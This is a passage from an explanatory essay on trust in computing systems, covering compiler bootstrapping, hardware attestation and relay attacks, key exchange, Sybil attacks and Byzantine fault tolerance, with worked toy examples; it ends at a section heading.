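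Attackers have targeted compilers and the tools around them. In 2009 a virus called Win32.Induc infected compilers for the language Delphi, which then infected every program they compiled. In 2015 attackers persuaded developers to use an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the altered copy put malicious code in more than 4,000 apps.

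### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to make the first binary so small that people can check it by hand, and then build everything else from source. In 2023 the developers of GNU Guix, a version of Linux, announced that they could build its more than 22,000 packages from a program of 357 bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes the chain of tools:

1. The 357-byte seed, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring comments. For example, it turns the digits 58 into the byte 58, which is a processor instruction. Its own source has the same form, so a reader can compare the binary with the source byte by byte.
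2. hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple subset of C.
3. M2-Planet builds Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme that consists of about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes comes with a C compiler that is written in Scheme.
4. That compiler builds tcc, the compiler from Wheeler's first test.
5. tcc builds an old version of GCC, 2.95.3, and further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4 and the rest of the system.

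The chain uses such old software partly because newer versions need more tools to build. Since 2013, for instance, building GCC has required a compiler for C++, a more complicated language than C.

Mes's developers also made the first publicly known use of diverse double-compiling by anyone other than Wheeler. They built its C compiler on three versions of Linux, with a different major version of GCC on each, and later used tcc as well. All the results were identical. Wheeler welcomes this but says it increases confidence only to a limited extent, because versions of the same compiler running on similar systems are not very diverse.

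Guix has to trust more than the 357-byte seed. In 2023 it still ran the first builds with a ready-made copy, about 25 MiB in size, of Guile, another Scheme interpreter. That copy is more than 70,000 times the size of the seed, and a corrupt one could alter the programs it helped to build. GNU's manual for Mes describes this binary as "taken for granted" for now and lists removing it from the early steps as the next priority. The builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every file that a compiler reads or writes.

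Some programmers therefore disputed the name "full-source". In the mailing-list discussion *GNU Mes 0.25 released*, ahojlm (2023) argued that it should mean depending on nothing but source. A defender of the name had replied that the point was to avoid starting with a C compiler and its related tools. Another objection in the discussion was that others had completed such a bootstrap earlier, contrary to Guix's announcement. The critics preferred a project called VSOBFS, which starts from several different sets of ordinary C tools so that no single set has to be trusted.

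The two approaches can support each other. A short chain leaves fewer binaries to check, and diverse double-compiling can check those that remain.

### Has anyone fixed it?

In October 2025 Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, who wrote Mes, replied by email to a popular video that called Thompson's attack the original sin of computing "that no one can fix". The subject line, *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes "Trusting Trust -- No one can fix this"?* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025), raises the possibility that Mes has fixed it. In the email, Nieuwenhuizen writes "I cannot yet fully claim" a complete fix, but thinks the project is close.

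By then the seed had shrunk from 357 bytes to 181. Progress on the larger binaries matters more, because 357 bytes were already few enough to check by hand. Nieuwenhuizen says that a separate project, live-bootstrap, now goes further than Guix, and that two others, Boot2now and Fiwix, provide a minimal kernel to run the chain, so it no longer has to start on a Linux binary.

Wheeler also rejects the video's title, and he is right that the attack is detectable in principle. A tester with a sufficiently different compiler can expose it, and Goerigk's corrupt compiler failed the test as it should. But someone has to run the test, and most people install binaries they have not compared with any source. Cox writes that "approximately no one" makes this comparison, even for open-source systems such as Linux.

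A system built entirely from inspected source still runs on a processor, which may have its own back door. Thompson had already warned that a well-hidden back door in microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor works, would be almost impossible to detect.

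## Machines that report on their own state

Suppose an engineer has used a compiler that passed Wheeler's test to build clean software for the computer that runs the dam. She still needs to know that the computer is running this software. If she queries it over the network, corrupt software can send the same answer as clean software. Attestation is meant to solve this problem. An attestation is a signed report of what software a machine is running, and the signature comes from a part of the machine that the software does not control.

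In ordinary PCs and servers, that part is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip with its own private key and a few protected registers that each hold one hash.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small built-in program runs first and loads the rest of the firmware, the firmware loads a boot loader, and the boot loader loads the operating system's kernel. In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage and sends this hash, called a measurement, to the chip before running that stage. A corrupt kernel cannot hide its hash, because the chip has it before the kernel starts.

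Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only send the chip a measurement, which the chip combines with the old value:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

In a toy version, the "hash" is three times the register's old value plus the measurement, keeping only the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the three stages have measurements 17, 42 and 8. The register goes to 17, then 93, then 87. If the first two stages ran in the opposite order, it would end at 37. A corrupt kernel could easily work out an extra measurement that would bring this toy register back to 87, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash.

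Nobody can tell from the final value which programs ran, so the computer also keeps a log of the measurements outside the chip. The log needs no protection because whoever checks the report repeats the calculation from it, and the result will not match the register if someone has altered an entry.

Measured boot does not stop corrupt software from running. It only records that it ran, and somebody else has to look at the record.

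### The signed report

The verifier is the person or program that checks the report. It sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip signs the nonce together with the contents of the register. Without the nonce, a corrupted machine could resend a report from before it was corrupted.

The verifier also needs to know whose key made the signature. The chip's maker supplies a certificate, a signed statement that the chip's public key belongs to a genuine TPM.

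Many newer processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents the rest of the machine should not be able to read or change. *SinClave* (2023) describes the same sequence of nonce, measurement, signature and certificate for two TEEs, Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which attest to a single program or virtual machine. For network equipment with TPMs, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out a workflow that has the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

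Each link in this chain rests on a different party:

| What the verifier has to believe | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The first program measured the next stage correctly | Nothing in the report; this program is a trust anchor |
| Each later stage measured its successor correctly | The hash of that stage, which the stage before it recorded |
| The register reflects the measurements that the chip received | The design of the chip |
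| The report is new and the chip's key signed it | The nonce and the signature |
| The key belongs to a genuine chip | The maker's certificate |
| The hashes belong to harmless software | Whoever wrote or inspected the software |

A corrupt machine would have trouble producing a report with the right hashes, so the report is evidence, unlike the auditor's yes. But if the first program to run is corrupt, it can send the chip the hash of clean firmware and then run something else. A hash also identifies a program without showing whether it has bugs, and an intruder who exploits a bug after start-up does not change the measurements already taken.

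### Which chip answered?

The maker's certificate proves only that some genuine chip signed the report. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008), Parno showed why this is not enough. Suppose a user asks the TPM for a report on a computer that may contain malware. The malware forwards her request to a genuine TPM in the attacker's computer, which has loaded clean software, and passes back the answer. The nonce is fresh and the signature and certificate are valid, but the hashes accurately describe the attacker's computer instead of hers. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, because the attacker replaces the user's chip with his own as a cuckoo replaces another bird's egg.

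The user receives the same kind of messages whether the answer comes from the chip in front of her or from the attacker's chip. Any rule that accepts a report from her own chip will therefore also accept one relayed from the attacker's. Computer scientists call this an indistinguishability argument. It relies on the fact that someone who sees the same thing in two situations has to act the same way in both.

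The remote chip cannot help her either. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) points out that the chip works correctly, but the relayed request looks like any other. A chip cannot even identify the device it is in. The paper gives the example of a confidential meeting whose host wants proof that the guests' phones have their microphones off. Each phone keeps a protected log of microphone use and can attest to it. A dishonest guest can record the meeting and supply the log from an accomplice's phone, whose microphone really is off.

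Parno also expressed the problem in formal logic. Alice vouches for the physical security of her computer C, and the attacker has a chip M in a machine of his own that is not physically secure. Parno's six axioms amount to four rules:

1. If a trusted person vouches for a computer's physical security, it is physically secure.
2. A chip in a physically secure computer is trustworthy, and a chip in any other computer is not.
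3. A computer with a trustworthy chip is trustworthy, because the chip can attest to its software. A computer with an untrustworthy chip is not.
4. If a computer reports that a chip is inside it, the chip is inside it.

Malware makes C report that M is inside it, so rule 4 implies that M is inside C. Since C is physically secure, rules 2 and 3 imply that M and C are both trustworthy. But M is also in the attacker's machine, so rule 2 implies that M is untrustworthy and rule 3 then implies that C is too, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

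One way to remove the contradiction is to change a rule, and Parno argues that it should be rule 4, because the others are basic to the problem. Rule 4 relies on a report from the computer under suspicion. In practice, Alice would not notice the contradiction, because she doesn't know about the attacker's machine and would reach only the first conclusion, that C is trustworthy.

### A wire or a label

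Disconnecting the computer from the network does not necessarily solve the problem, because none of the four rules mentions a network. The TPM is specified to protect only against attacks by software. An attacker who owns a chip might extract its private key and give it to the malware, which could then imitate the chip without contacting anyone.

Timing the answer did not help in 2008 either. A relayed answer travels further and so arrives later, but TPMs then took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied a lot. Light could circle the earth about four times in half a second, so the extra delay would not stand out.

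Removing the malware first would work, but the user wanted the report in order to find out whether there was any malware.

The remaining remedies replace rule 4 with a better source of information about where the chip is. One is a port wired directly to the chip. Parno thought this the most secure option but an unlikely one, because manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector. Software on the computer handles whatever arrives through an ordinary USB cable and can send it elsewhere, so such a cable is not enough. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues add that making chips answer only requests that arrive by cable would not help, because the attacker could plug a cable into his own machine and repeat the request there.

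They propose using a fingerprint as the challenge. Many phones and laptops have a fingerprint sensor with a secure connection to the protected hardware. A person can touch the sensor on the device in front of her, and an attacker elsewhere would have to copy her finger within moments to repeat the challenge on his own device. Nobody has to register the fingerprint beforehand, because it serves to locate the device, not to identify the user. The method assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the hardware.

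The other kind of remedy relies on a fact that the user learns from somewhere else. For example, the manufacturer could print a hash of the chip's public key on the computer's case, and the user could type it into a small device that checks the report. Parno preferred this option among those that manufacturers could plausibly adopt. It works less well for a public computer, where someone could replace the label. A third party could instead certify which chip is in which computer, but it would first have to find that out by one of the other methods.

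### Leaving malware no room

Another approach needs no chip. Some computations run faster on a clean machine than on one where malware has to imitate a clean machine and hide itself, so a late answer reveals the malware. Early versions of this test lacked a proof that an attacker could not find a faster program. Their verifiers also allowed for small timing variations, typically 0.2% to 2.6%, and malware could use that extra time.

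Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, provide such a proof. Their verifier is a trusted device attached to the suspect machine, and the basic test has four steps:

1. The verifier tells the machine to fill its entire memory with content that the verifier has chosen, including the program for the test.
2. It sends random numbers, which fill the machine's general-purpose registers and select one computation from a large family.
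3. The machine carries out the computation on its whole memory and returns the result.
4. The verifier accepts only if the result is correct and arrives on time.

The computation treats the words in memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose the memory holds 2, 5 and 3, the random number is 4, and we keep only remainders after division by 7. The machine starts with the first word and repeatedly multiplies by 4 and adds the next word. It gets 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, which leaves 6, and then 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, which also leaves 6. If malware has replaced the 5 with a 6, the final result is 3 instead of 6. In the real test, the machine first combines each word with a number calculated from the random numbers in its registers. This keeps the registers in use, so malware cannot hide there.

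Malware could still give the right answer if it had saved a copy of the missing 5, but the memory is already full, and fetching a word from elsewhere takes time. Gligor and Woo prove that, in their mathematical model of a computer, the probability that an attacker beats the program's limits on memory or time and still returns the right result is at most 3/p, where p is the prime used for the remainders and is close to 2³¹ on a 32-bit machine. The bound holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power to prepare the malware.

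The test itself relies on the machine being tested. Before it begins, the machine has to switch off interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and run other code, because malware could set one to go off after the test. But a corrupt machine might skip the instructions that switch them off. Gligor and Woo solve this by placing these instructions in the memory that the test covers, and choosing them so that skipping any of them changes at least one word of the input. A machine that skips one will almost certainly get the wrong result or take too long.

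Disk controllers, network cards and other parts have their own processors and memory, where malware can survive a restart. The verifier has to test all of them at the same time, because otherwise one could help another with its computation or reinfect it afterwards. With 16 such devices, the probability that malware survives one run is at most 9 × 16/p, or about 1 in 15 million. A second run reduces this bound to about 1 in 220 trillion.

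In preliminary measurements on a small 32-bit computer with 512 megabytes of memory, the computation took close to 700 seconds. That seems acceptable for an occasional check, though the measurements covered only one type of hardware.

Gligor and Woo call their result unconditional because it needs no secret key, no trusted chip in the suspect machine and no limit on the attacker's computing power. It does need several physical assumptions in their place:

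- The specifications of the processor, memory and device controllers are correct. If someone had secretly added memory or a faster processor, malware would have the room or time it needs.
- The verifier has a source of true random numbers that the attacker cannot predict.
- The verifier's own device is trustworthy and out of the attacker's reach.
- The connection between the verifier and the machine is local, and so fast and steady that the machine has no time to get help from outside. It must not pass through any controller that the verifier is testing.
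- The verifier can measure the running time precisely, which requires control over features such as caches, the small fast memories that can speed up a program.

Gligor and Woo argue that the security of a secret key installed by a manufacturer depends on the manufacturer's ability and willingness to protect it, which outsiders cannot know. Their method still depends on the manufacturer to describe the hardware correctly, but this seems an improvement because many people can compare a published specification with real machines, while nobody can inspect a secret key without endangering it. However, their test works only on a machine within reach and before the operating system starts, and their proposed verifier would connect to the machine's main internal data path. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) also uses timing to look for malware, in embedded devices such as industrial controllers and medical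 instruments. For a server in somebody else's building, attestation by a chip remains the usual method.

### How far to rely on today's hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys or forge reports from Intel and AMD processors, as SC Media reported in October 2025 and again in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. ETH Zurich researchers also showed that a malicious cloud company could forge reports on AMD servers without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

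AMD acknowledged the flaw that ETH Zurich found and issued firmware updates. But AMD and Intel both said that the physical attacks were outside what their hardware is designed to resist, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research did not change this position. The researchers who disclosed the most recent physical attack in September 2026 said that no simple software patch could fix it.

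Attestation is therefore still useful evidence about a server with up-to-date firmware, if the verifier trusts whoever has physical access to it. It is much weaker evidence if the verifier doesn't trust the server's owner. Many cloud customers want attestation for this case, because they have only the reports from machines that the cloud company holds.

Parno's problem makes this worse. If a verifier accepts a report from any genuine chip, an attacker may be able to use the key from a chip he has instead of breaking the one in the server she is checking. This works at least until the maker learns of the theft and cancels that key.

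An attacker can also relay an attestation without stealing a key. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on seven ways of tying an attestation to the encrypted connection that carries it. None of them prevented relay attacks. The problem affected real systems, including one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp data. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), on proving that a protected virtual machine runs in a particular data centre, treats relaying as the primary threat.

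*PRA-TLS* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which two protected programs each derive a secret key from the machine they run on. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other tries to decrypt it. Decryption succeeds only if both programs are on the same machine, so the verifier can detect a report from a different one. But a customer also needs to know where that machine is and who can open its case, and matching keys don't establish either.

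*TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses this by having the organisation that runs the machines vouch for them in advance and take responsibility for their physical security. The organisation's certificate serves the same purpose as the label on Parno's computer case. A customer who trusts the organisation can rule out a chip in an attacker's home, but she has no protection if the organisation itself tampers with its servers.

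## Strangers, keys and invented identities

A certificate is useful only to someone who already has the right public key to check it. If a customer downloads the chip maker's key over the same network as the attestation, an attacker can replace the key with his own and sign a false certificate to match.

Suppose Alice and Bob have never met and share no secret. They can reach each other only through a network controlled by an adversary, who can read, change, delete and invent messages. Neither can tell whether the other is really there.

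### One conversation or two

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key while someone listened. A toy version uses two public numbers, 2 and 19:

1. Alice picks a secret number, 5. She computes 2⁵ = 32, divides by 19 and sends Bob the remainder, 13.
2. Bob picks 7. He computes 2⁷ = 128 and sends Alice the remainder, 14.
3. Alice raises 14 to the power 5 and Bob raises 13 to the power 7. Both get the remainder 10, because both have computed 2³⁵ in a roundabout way. This is their key.

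An eavesdropper sees only 13 and 14. When the numbers are suitably chosen and hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to compute the key from the exchanged values on an ordinary computer. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman asked for this kind of protection against a third party who overhears the exchange.

An adversary who can change messages can read the conversation without solving that problem. He picks his own secret, 8, computes 2⁸ = 256, and sends the remainder, 9, to Alice and Bob in place of the numbers they sent each other. Alice now computes the key 16 and Bob computes 4. The adversary can compute both keys, since 13⁸ leaves a remainder of 16 and 14⁸ leaves 4. He decrypts each message from Alice with one key, reads it, and encrypts it for Bob with the other.

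Bob could sign his number, but Alice would then need his public key, and the adversary can replace that too. No protocol avoids this problem. The adversary can either pass on every message unchanged or answer Alice himself by running the program an honest Bob would run, with his own random numbers. Bob has nothing that the adversary lacks, so any series of messages is equally likely to reach Alice in both cases, and she will accept the adversary as often as she would accept Bob. This is another indistinguishability argument, like Parno's about the two chips. The adversary needs no more computing power than Bob, so basing the protocol on a harder mathematical problem would not stop him.

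The argument fails once Bob has something that Alice can recognise and the adversary cannot reproduce, such as a password they agreed on earlier or a voice she knows.

Strangers can still achieve a weaker form of authentication. *Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes entity authentication, in which Alice knows that she is talking to Bob, from session authentication, in which she knows only that she is talking to the same party throughout. If that party is honest, nobody else can interfere with its messages. With session authentication, a journalist could correspond for months with an anonymous source and judge the source by what it had sent so far, without knowing who it was.

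### Channels come from channels

Two parties can't create a secure channel from nothing, and two formal treatments from the 1990s extend this to whole networks. Boyd (1993), in *Security Architectures Using Formal Methods*, models systems whose users form new channels by passing keys to one another. Only the intended recipient can read a confidentiality channel, and only the stated sender can write on an authentication channel. Boyd proves that a user who has a confidentiality channel to her or an authentication channel from her must have had at least one of the two at every earlier stage, so someone who starts with neither can't get either by exchanging keys. The first keys therefore have to arrive by physical means, such as a courier.

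The theorem can expose a bad design before anyone examines the details. In an example Boyd takes from the cryptographer Rainer Rueppel, every user knows the public key of a key management centre. To talk privately, Alice and Bob each choose a random key and send it to the centre, encrypted with the centre's public key. The centre picks a session key and sends it to both of them, encrypting each copy with the key that the recipient sent.

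Only the centre can read the requests, but it can't tell who sent them. An adversary can send his own key in Bob's name, and the centre will give him the session key that Alice believes she shares with Bob. Boyd reaches the same conclusion without tracing the messages. The centre's public key provides a confidentiality channel to the centre, but there is no confidentiality channel to any user or authentication channel from any user, so no protocol can create either.

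Maurer and Schmid, in *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks* (1994), describe the same limit with a notation. They draw a channel as an arrow and put a dot at an end to which one user has exclusive access. A mailbox that only Bob can unlock has a dot at Bob's end, and a notice board behind glass that only Alice can unlock has a dot at Alice's end. Cryptography can replace one channel with another, such as a courier's route with an ordinary phone line, but the dots stay with the users who had them. Alice and Bob can set up a secure channel of their own exactly when each has had a dot on some earlier channel between them.

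Maurer and Schmid thought it impossible to prove that no cryptographic method can create a dot or move it to another user, so they state this as an axiom. Boyd has a proof, but it covers only the ways of passing keys that his model allows. For two strangers, the impersonation argument is more convincing than either, because it covers any protocol they might run.

The notation also shows what Diffie and Hellman contributed. Suppose Alice and Bob read their numbers to each other over an open phone line, and each knows the other's voice. Anyone can listen, but if nobody can imitate them, each has a dot on the line. The Diffie-Hellman exchange turns this authentic but public channel into a private one, which Maurer and Schmid say conventional cryptography could not do, though it still depends on Alice and Bob recognizing each other's voices.

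If every pair of users had to meet to exchange keys, ten users would need 45 meetings and a thousand would need 499,500. A trusted intermediary reduces this to one meeting per user. If Alice has given her public key to Tom in person, and Bob has Tom's, Tom can sign a certificate for Alice's key. Bob can then check Alice's signatures, provided he trusts Tom. Chains of several intermediaries work too, and Boyd proves that any two users can communicate securely if such a chain leads from each to the other.

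However, Bob has to trust every intermediary in the chain, and Maurer and Schmid point out that a single dishonest one can destroy the security of everyone who relies on it. They compare the chain to a company whose president hires managers who hire other managers. Some of them will be incompetent or dishonest, which a company can usually survive but a chain of certificates can't. They therefore recommend having many separate chains. Maurer's later paper, *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure*, treats the belief that a key is authentic separately from the belief that its owner is trustworthy. Tom may know that a key is Alice's and still be wrong about whether she checks other people's keys carefully.

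### Splitting a committee

Barak and colleagues asked what a group could achieve without authenticated channels, which they say all research on secure joint computation before 2005 had assumed. They found that an adversary can always divide the honest members into separate groups and impersonate all the missing members to each group, but that a suitable protocol can prevent anything worse.

The protocol begins as follows:

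1. Each member generates a new pair of keys and sends the public key to all the others.
2. Each member waits for a key from everyone else, signs the complete list of keys and sends out the signed list.
3. Each member checks that all the signed lists are identical, and stops if they are not.

If Alice received Bob's real key, the adversary cannot forge Bob's signature, so Alice will see which list Bob has and go on only if it matches hers. If the adversary replaced Bob's key, Alice and Bob have different lists and belong to different groups. Members then attach the list to every message they sign, so the adversary cannot reuse a message from one group in another. Inside each group, the computation is as secure as it would be with authenticated channels. The adversary's remaining advantage is that he can finish with one group and use what he learned there to choose his messages to the next.

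That is still enough to ruin a vote. Suppose ten honest governors are split five to five on opening the dam's gate, which takes six votes. The adversary puts three supporters and three opponents in one group and the other four governors in a second. He impersonates the four missing governors to the first group and votes yes for each, so that group records seven votes in favour. He impersonates the six missing governors to the second group and votes no for each, so that group records eight votes against. Each governor followed the rules and saw ten properly signed votes.

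Barak and colleagues acknowledge that no protocol can guarantee agreement in this setting, since members of different groups never communicate. An honest majority doesn't help either, because the adversary can make every group so small that the members he impersonates outnumber the real ones.

The result is more useful when the members share even a weak secret. If Alice and Bob both know a password, they can use the protocol to compare passwords and receive a strong key if the passwords match. An adversary who comes between them gets two guesses, one with each. For a random six-digit code, his chance of success is at most two in a million per run, and a wrong guess gives him no key. This is consistent with Boyd, since the code is itself a very short shared key.

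### What a shared random string can do

Some tasks need outside help even when everyone knows who sent each message. One is commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. Suppose a bidder commits to a price. The auctioneer can't read it until the bidder opens the envelope, and the bidder can't change it after sealing.

Two people can make a secure commitment, such as a sealed bid, without help if they run no other protocols at the same time. If other protocols are running, the commitment may fail. For example, a rival might turn someone's sealed bid into one for a related amount without learning either amount. In *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001), Canetti and Fischlin therefore require a commitment to be as good as handing a sealed envelope to a perfectly trusted party, whatever other protocols are running. They prove that no protocol between two people alone can achieve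 this, even with authenticated channels.

To show that a protocol meets the requirement, a cryptographer has to supply a simulator, a program that converts any attack on the protocol into an equivalent attack on the trusted party. When the person making the commitment is dishonest, the simulator has to give the trusted party the committed value before it is revealed, so it has to extract that value from the messages alone.

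Suppose a proof that the protocol is secure against dishonest bidders relies on a simulator that can work out a bidder's price from her messages. Without outside help, the simulator has no advantage over an ordinary participant. A dishonest auctioneer can therefore run it himself on an honest bidder's messages and learn her price early, so the protocol is insecure against auctioneers.

Canetti and Fischlin remove the difficulty with a common reference string, a random string that somebody generates beforehand in a prescribed way and everyone can read. One of their two schemes builds on an earlier scheme by the cryptographer Moni Naor for committing to a single bit. Their version uses a program G that stretches a random string of n bits into a random-looking string of 4n bits, the same length as the reference string σ.

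- To commit to 0, pick a random r and send G(r).
- To commit to 1, pick a random r and send G(r) with a bit flipped wherever σ has a 1.
- To open the commitment, reveal the bit and r.

Since G's output looks random, the receiver can't tell which bit the sender committed to. To cheat, the sender would need two strings, r₀ and r₁, for which G(r₀) and G(r₁) differ in exactly the places where σ has a 1. There are only 2²ⁿ pairs of strings but 2⁴ⁿ possible values of σ, so the chance that a random σ allows any cheating is at most 1 in 2²ⁿ.

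Whoever makes σ can cheat, though. She can choose r₀ and r₁ first and put a 1 in σ exactly where G(r₀) and G(r₁) differ, then send G(r₀) and later open it as either 0 or 1. Canetti and Fischlin's version also puts two public keys in the reference string, and anyone with the matching secrets can read other people's commitments. The simulator in their proof makes the string itself, so it has both powers, which an ordinary auctioneer lacks. A real string maker who kept the secrets would have them too, and Canetti and Fischlin state that the method requires full trust in whoever generates the string.

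Cryptographers use the term "setup assumption" for a string like this, or for any other outside help that must be in place before a protocol starts. In a survey of setup assumptions, Canetti writes that the resulting guarantee is only as meaningful as people's ability to provide the setup in practice. *Cryptography from Sunspots*, by Canetti, Pass and shelat, notes that this can be demanding, because existing security proofs fail if the string's distribution differs even slightly from the specified one.

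Canetti and Fischlin mention that helpers can replace the string if a majority of them stay honest. Damgård, Nielsen and Orlandi show in *On the Necessary and Sufficient Assumptions for UC Computation* that, given a standard cryptographic building block, an authority that registers keys can also replace it. The authority only has to ensure that each secret key is hard to compute from the public one.

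A common string would not help Alice recognise Bob, because the adversary can read it too and can still run Bob's program. Barak and colleagues say this explicitly, and they distinguish the trust needed for a common string from the trust needed for authenticated channels. The string requires everyone to trust a single maker, who has to act only once, while authenticated channels generally require every participant to have a certificate.

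### Ninety new governors

Even an authentic key shows only that messages come from whoever holds it. It doesn't show that two keys have different holders, and one person with a computer can generate thousands of key pairs in a minute.

Suppose ten governors have one vote each, and the group accepts anyone with a key as a member. If one of them registers ninety more keys, he controls 91 of the 100 votes. Raising the threshold from a simple majority to 90% would not stop him. A protocol that tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the members would not protect the group either, because he controls 91% of them. If the other nine governors ask a dozen members chosen at random to check a report independently, at least ten of the checks will probably come from him.

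Douceur named this kind of fraud in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He argued that, without a central authority, it is practically impossible to prevent in a large network of strangers. A member can learn about newcomers from a trusted agency, from her own tests, or from other members, and Douceur considered the case where there is no agency.

Two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, a member could send each newcomer a random number y and ask for numbers x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in twenty binary zeros. A newcomer needs about a million attempts on average to find them, but the member can check them with a single hash. If each newcomer must solve a different puzzle by a deadline, a governor with one computer should be able to solve only one.

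Douceur proves four limits on such tests, which we can apply to the ten governors:

- The test has to be easy enough for the honest governor with the slowest computer. Someone with 91 times as much computing power can pass it 91 times.
- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. If a puzzle takes an hour and people can register whenever they like, an ordinary computer can register ninety new names in less than four days.
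- Letting members vouch for newcomers makes things worse once a cheat has enough names. If the rule requires three vouchers, anyone with three accepted names can use them to admit as many others as he likes.
- If members vouch for one another, they have to run their tests at the same time too. Otherwise the cheat can take the test under one name for three of the honest governors, under another name for the next three, and under a third name for the last three. Each name then has three honest vouchers.

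In this example, a cheat can exploit the last two limits together. With a single slow computer, the cheat can get three names accepted by honest governors who test at different times, and those names can then vouch for any number of others.

Storage tests avoid part of the problem. A member can ask newcomers to keep a large file of random data and check at intervals that they still have it, so a cheat with ninety names would have to store ninety files indefinitely. But an honest member would also have to keep her file indefinitely, and the test is useful only if the file takes up most of her disk.

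The four limits are theorems, but Douceur's conclusion that nobody can satisfy the necessary conditions in practice is a judgment about large networks. It doesn't apply to ten people who can meet in a room, count one another and exchange keys, but it does apply if the governors are programs, because one operator may be running all ten.

Douceur also found that some systems that seemed to work without an authority implicitly relied on one. CFS, a system for storing files across many computers, identified each computer partly by its internet address. This limited false identities only because a central organisation controlled the supply of addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed change to the addressing system, intended to protect privacy and unrelated to CFS, would remove much of this protection.

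### Who decides what counts as one vote

A certificate authority restores the central body that Douceur's network lacks. In the governors' case, a registrar could check passports and give each person one certificate, which would stop the ninety registrations. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this as the only approach with the potential to eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to do this by hand or face to face, and cancel lost and stolen certificates.

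Browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm that a key belongs to a particular website. This doesn't show that different keys belong to different people, because one person may own any number of websites. Even for websites, users have to trust the authorities to check carefully and protect their own keys. In 2011 intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves a certificate for Google, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran.

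Proof of work, which the digital currency Bitcoin has used since 2009, bases influence on computing power instead of a count of people, so extra names add nothing. Participants compete to solve puzzles much like Douceur's, and whoever solves one may add the next entries to a shared record. Honest participants accept the valid version of the record that took the most work. If the ten governors have equal computers, the one with 91 names still has a tenth of the influence. But if he rents enough machines to have ten times the power of each of the others, he has 10/19 of the total, or about 53%, and can extend the record faster than the other nine together.

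Douceur's first limit still applies. Proof of work replaces trust in a registrar with the assumptions that no dishonest group has most of the computing power and that nobody has a secret shortcut for the puzzles. A newcomer also has to reach at least one honest participant, because an adversary who controls her whole connection can show her a record he made himself, although making a convincing one would take a lot of computation.

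Proof of stake gives participants votes in proportion to how much of the system's own currency they deposit, instead of how much computing power they have. A governor who divides a hundred coins among 91 names still has a hundred coins' worth of votes. These systems typically assume that honest participants own more than two thirds of the deposits, but nobody can confirm this from the accounts, because one person may own many of them.

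Newcomers face a further difficulty because the list of who owns what is part of the record that the owners vote on. People who sold their coins long ago still have their old keys, and could use them to sign a different history in which they never sold. This would cost them almost nothing, unlike creating a false record under proof of work. Ethereum, which switched to proof of stake in 2022, therefore has newcomers start from a recent checkpoint from a source they already trust. The current owners can't vouch for the checkpoint by voting, because a newcomer needs the checkpoint to identify them.

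## How many liars a group can survive

Suppose the ten governors have met and counted one another, and each can tell who sent every message. Some of them may still be dishonest or run on faulty hardware. A dishonest governor can tell some colleagues that he wants the dam's gate open and others that he wants it shut. The honest governors then count different votes and may reach opposite decisions.

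Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a component may do anything, including sending different information to different parties. Robert Shostak formulated the problem in 1978 at SRI International, during a NASA project to build a reliable computer out of several ordinary ones. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold it as a story about a Byzantine army, because Leslie Lamport had noticed that a good story draws attention to a problem.

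A Byzantine fault need not involve dishonesty. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty input unit that sends a borderline signal, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Engineers observed Byzantine errors during endurance tests of the US Navy's Virginia-class submarines.

### One commander and his lieutenants

In the story, a commander sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat". Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. The loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees two conditions, whatever the traitors do:

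- IC1: All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

A vote among governors reduces to this problem. Each governor in turn plays the commander and sends her vote as the order. By IC1, all honest governors end up with the same list of ten votes, and by IC2, the list contains every honest governor's real vote. The honest governors then all apply the same rule to this list.

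Lamport and colleagues make three assumptions about messages:

- A1: Every message arrives as the sender wrote it.
- A2: The receiver knows who sent it.
- A3: The receiver can tell when a message is missing.

A2 amounts to an authenticated channel, which strangers cannot create by themselves. A3 requires a known limit on message delay and clocks that roughly agree. The messages carry no signatures, so a lieutenant can lie about what the commander told him.

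### Why three generals are too few

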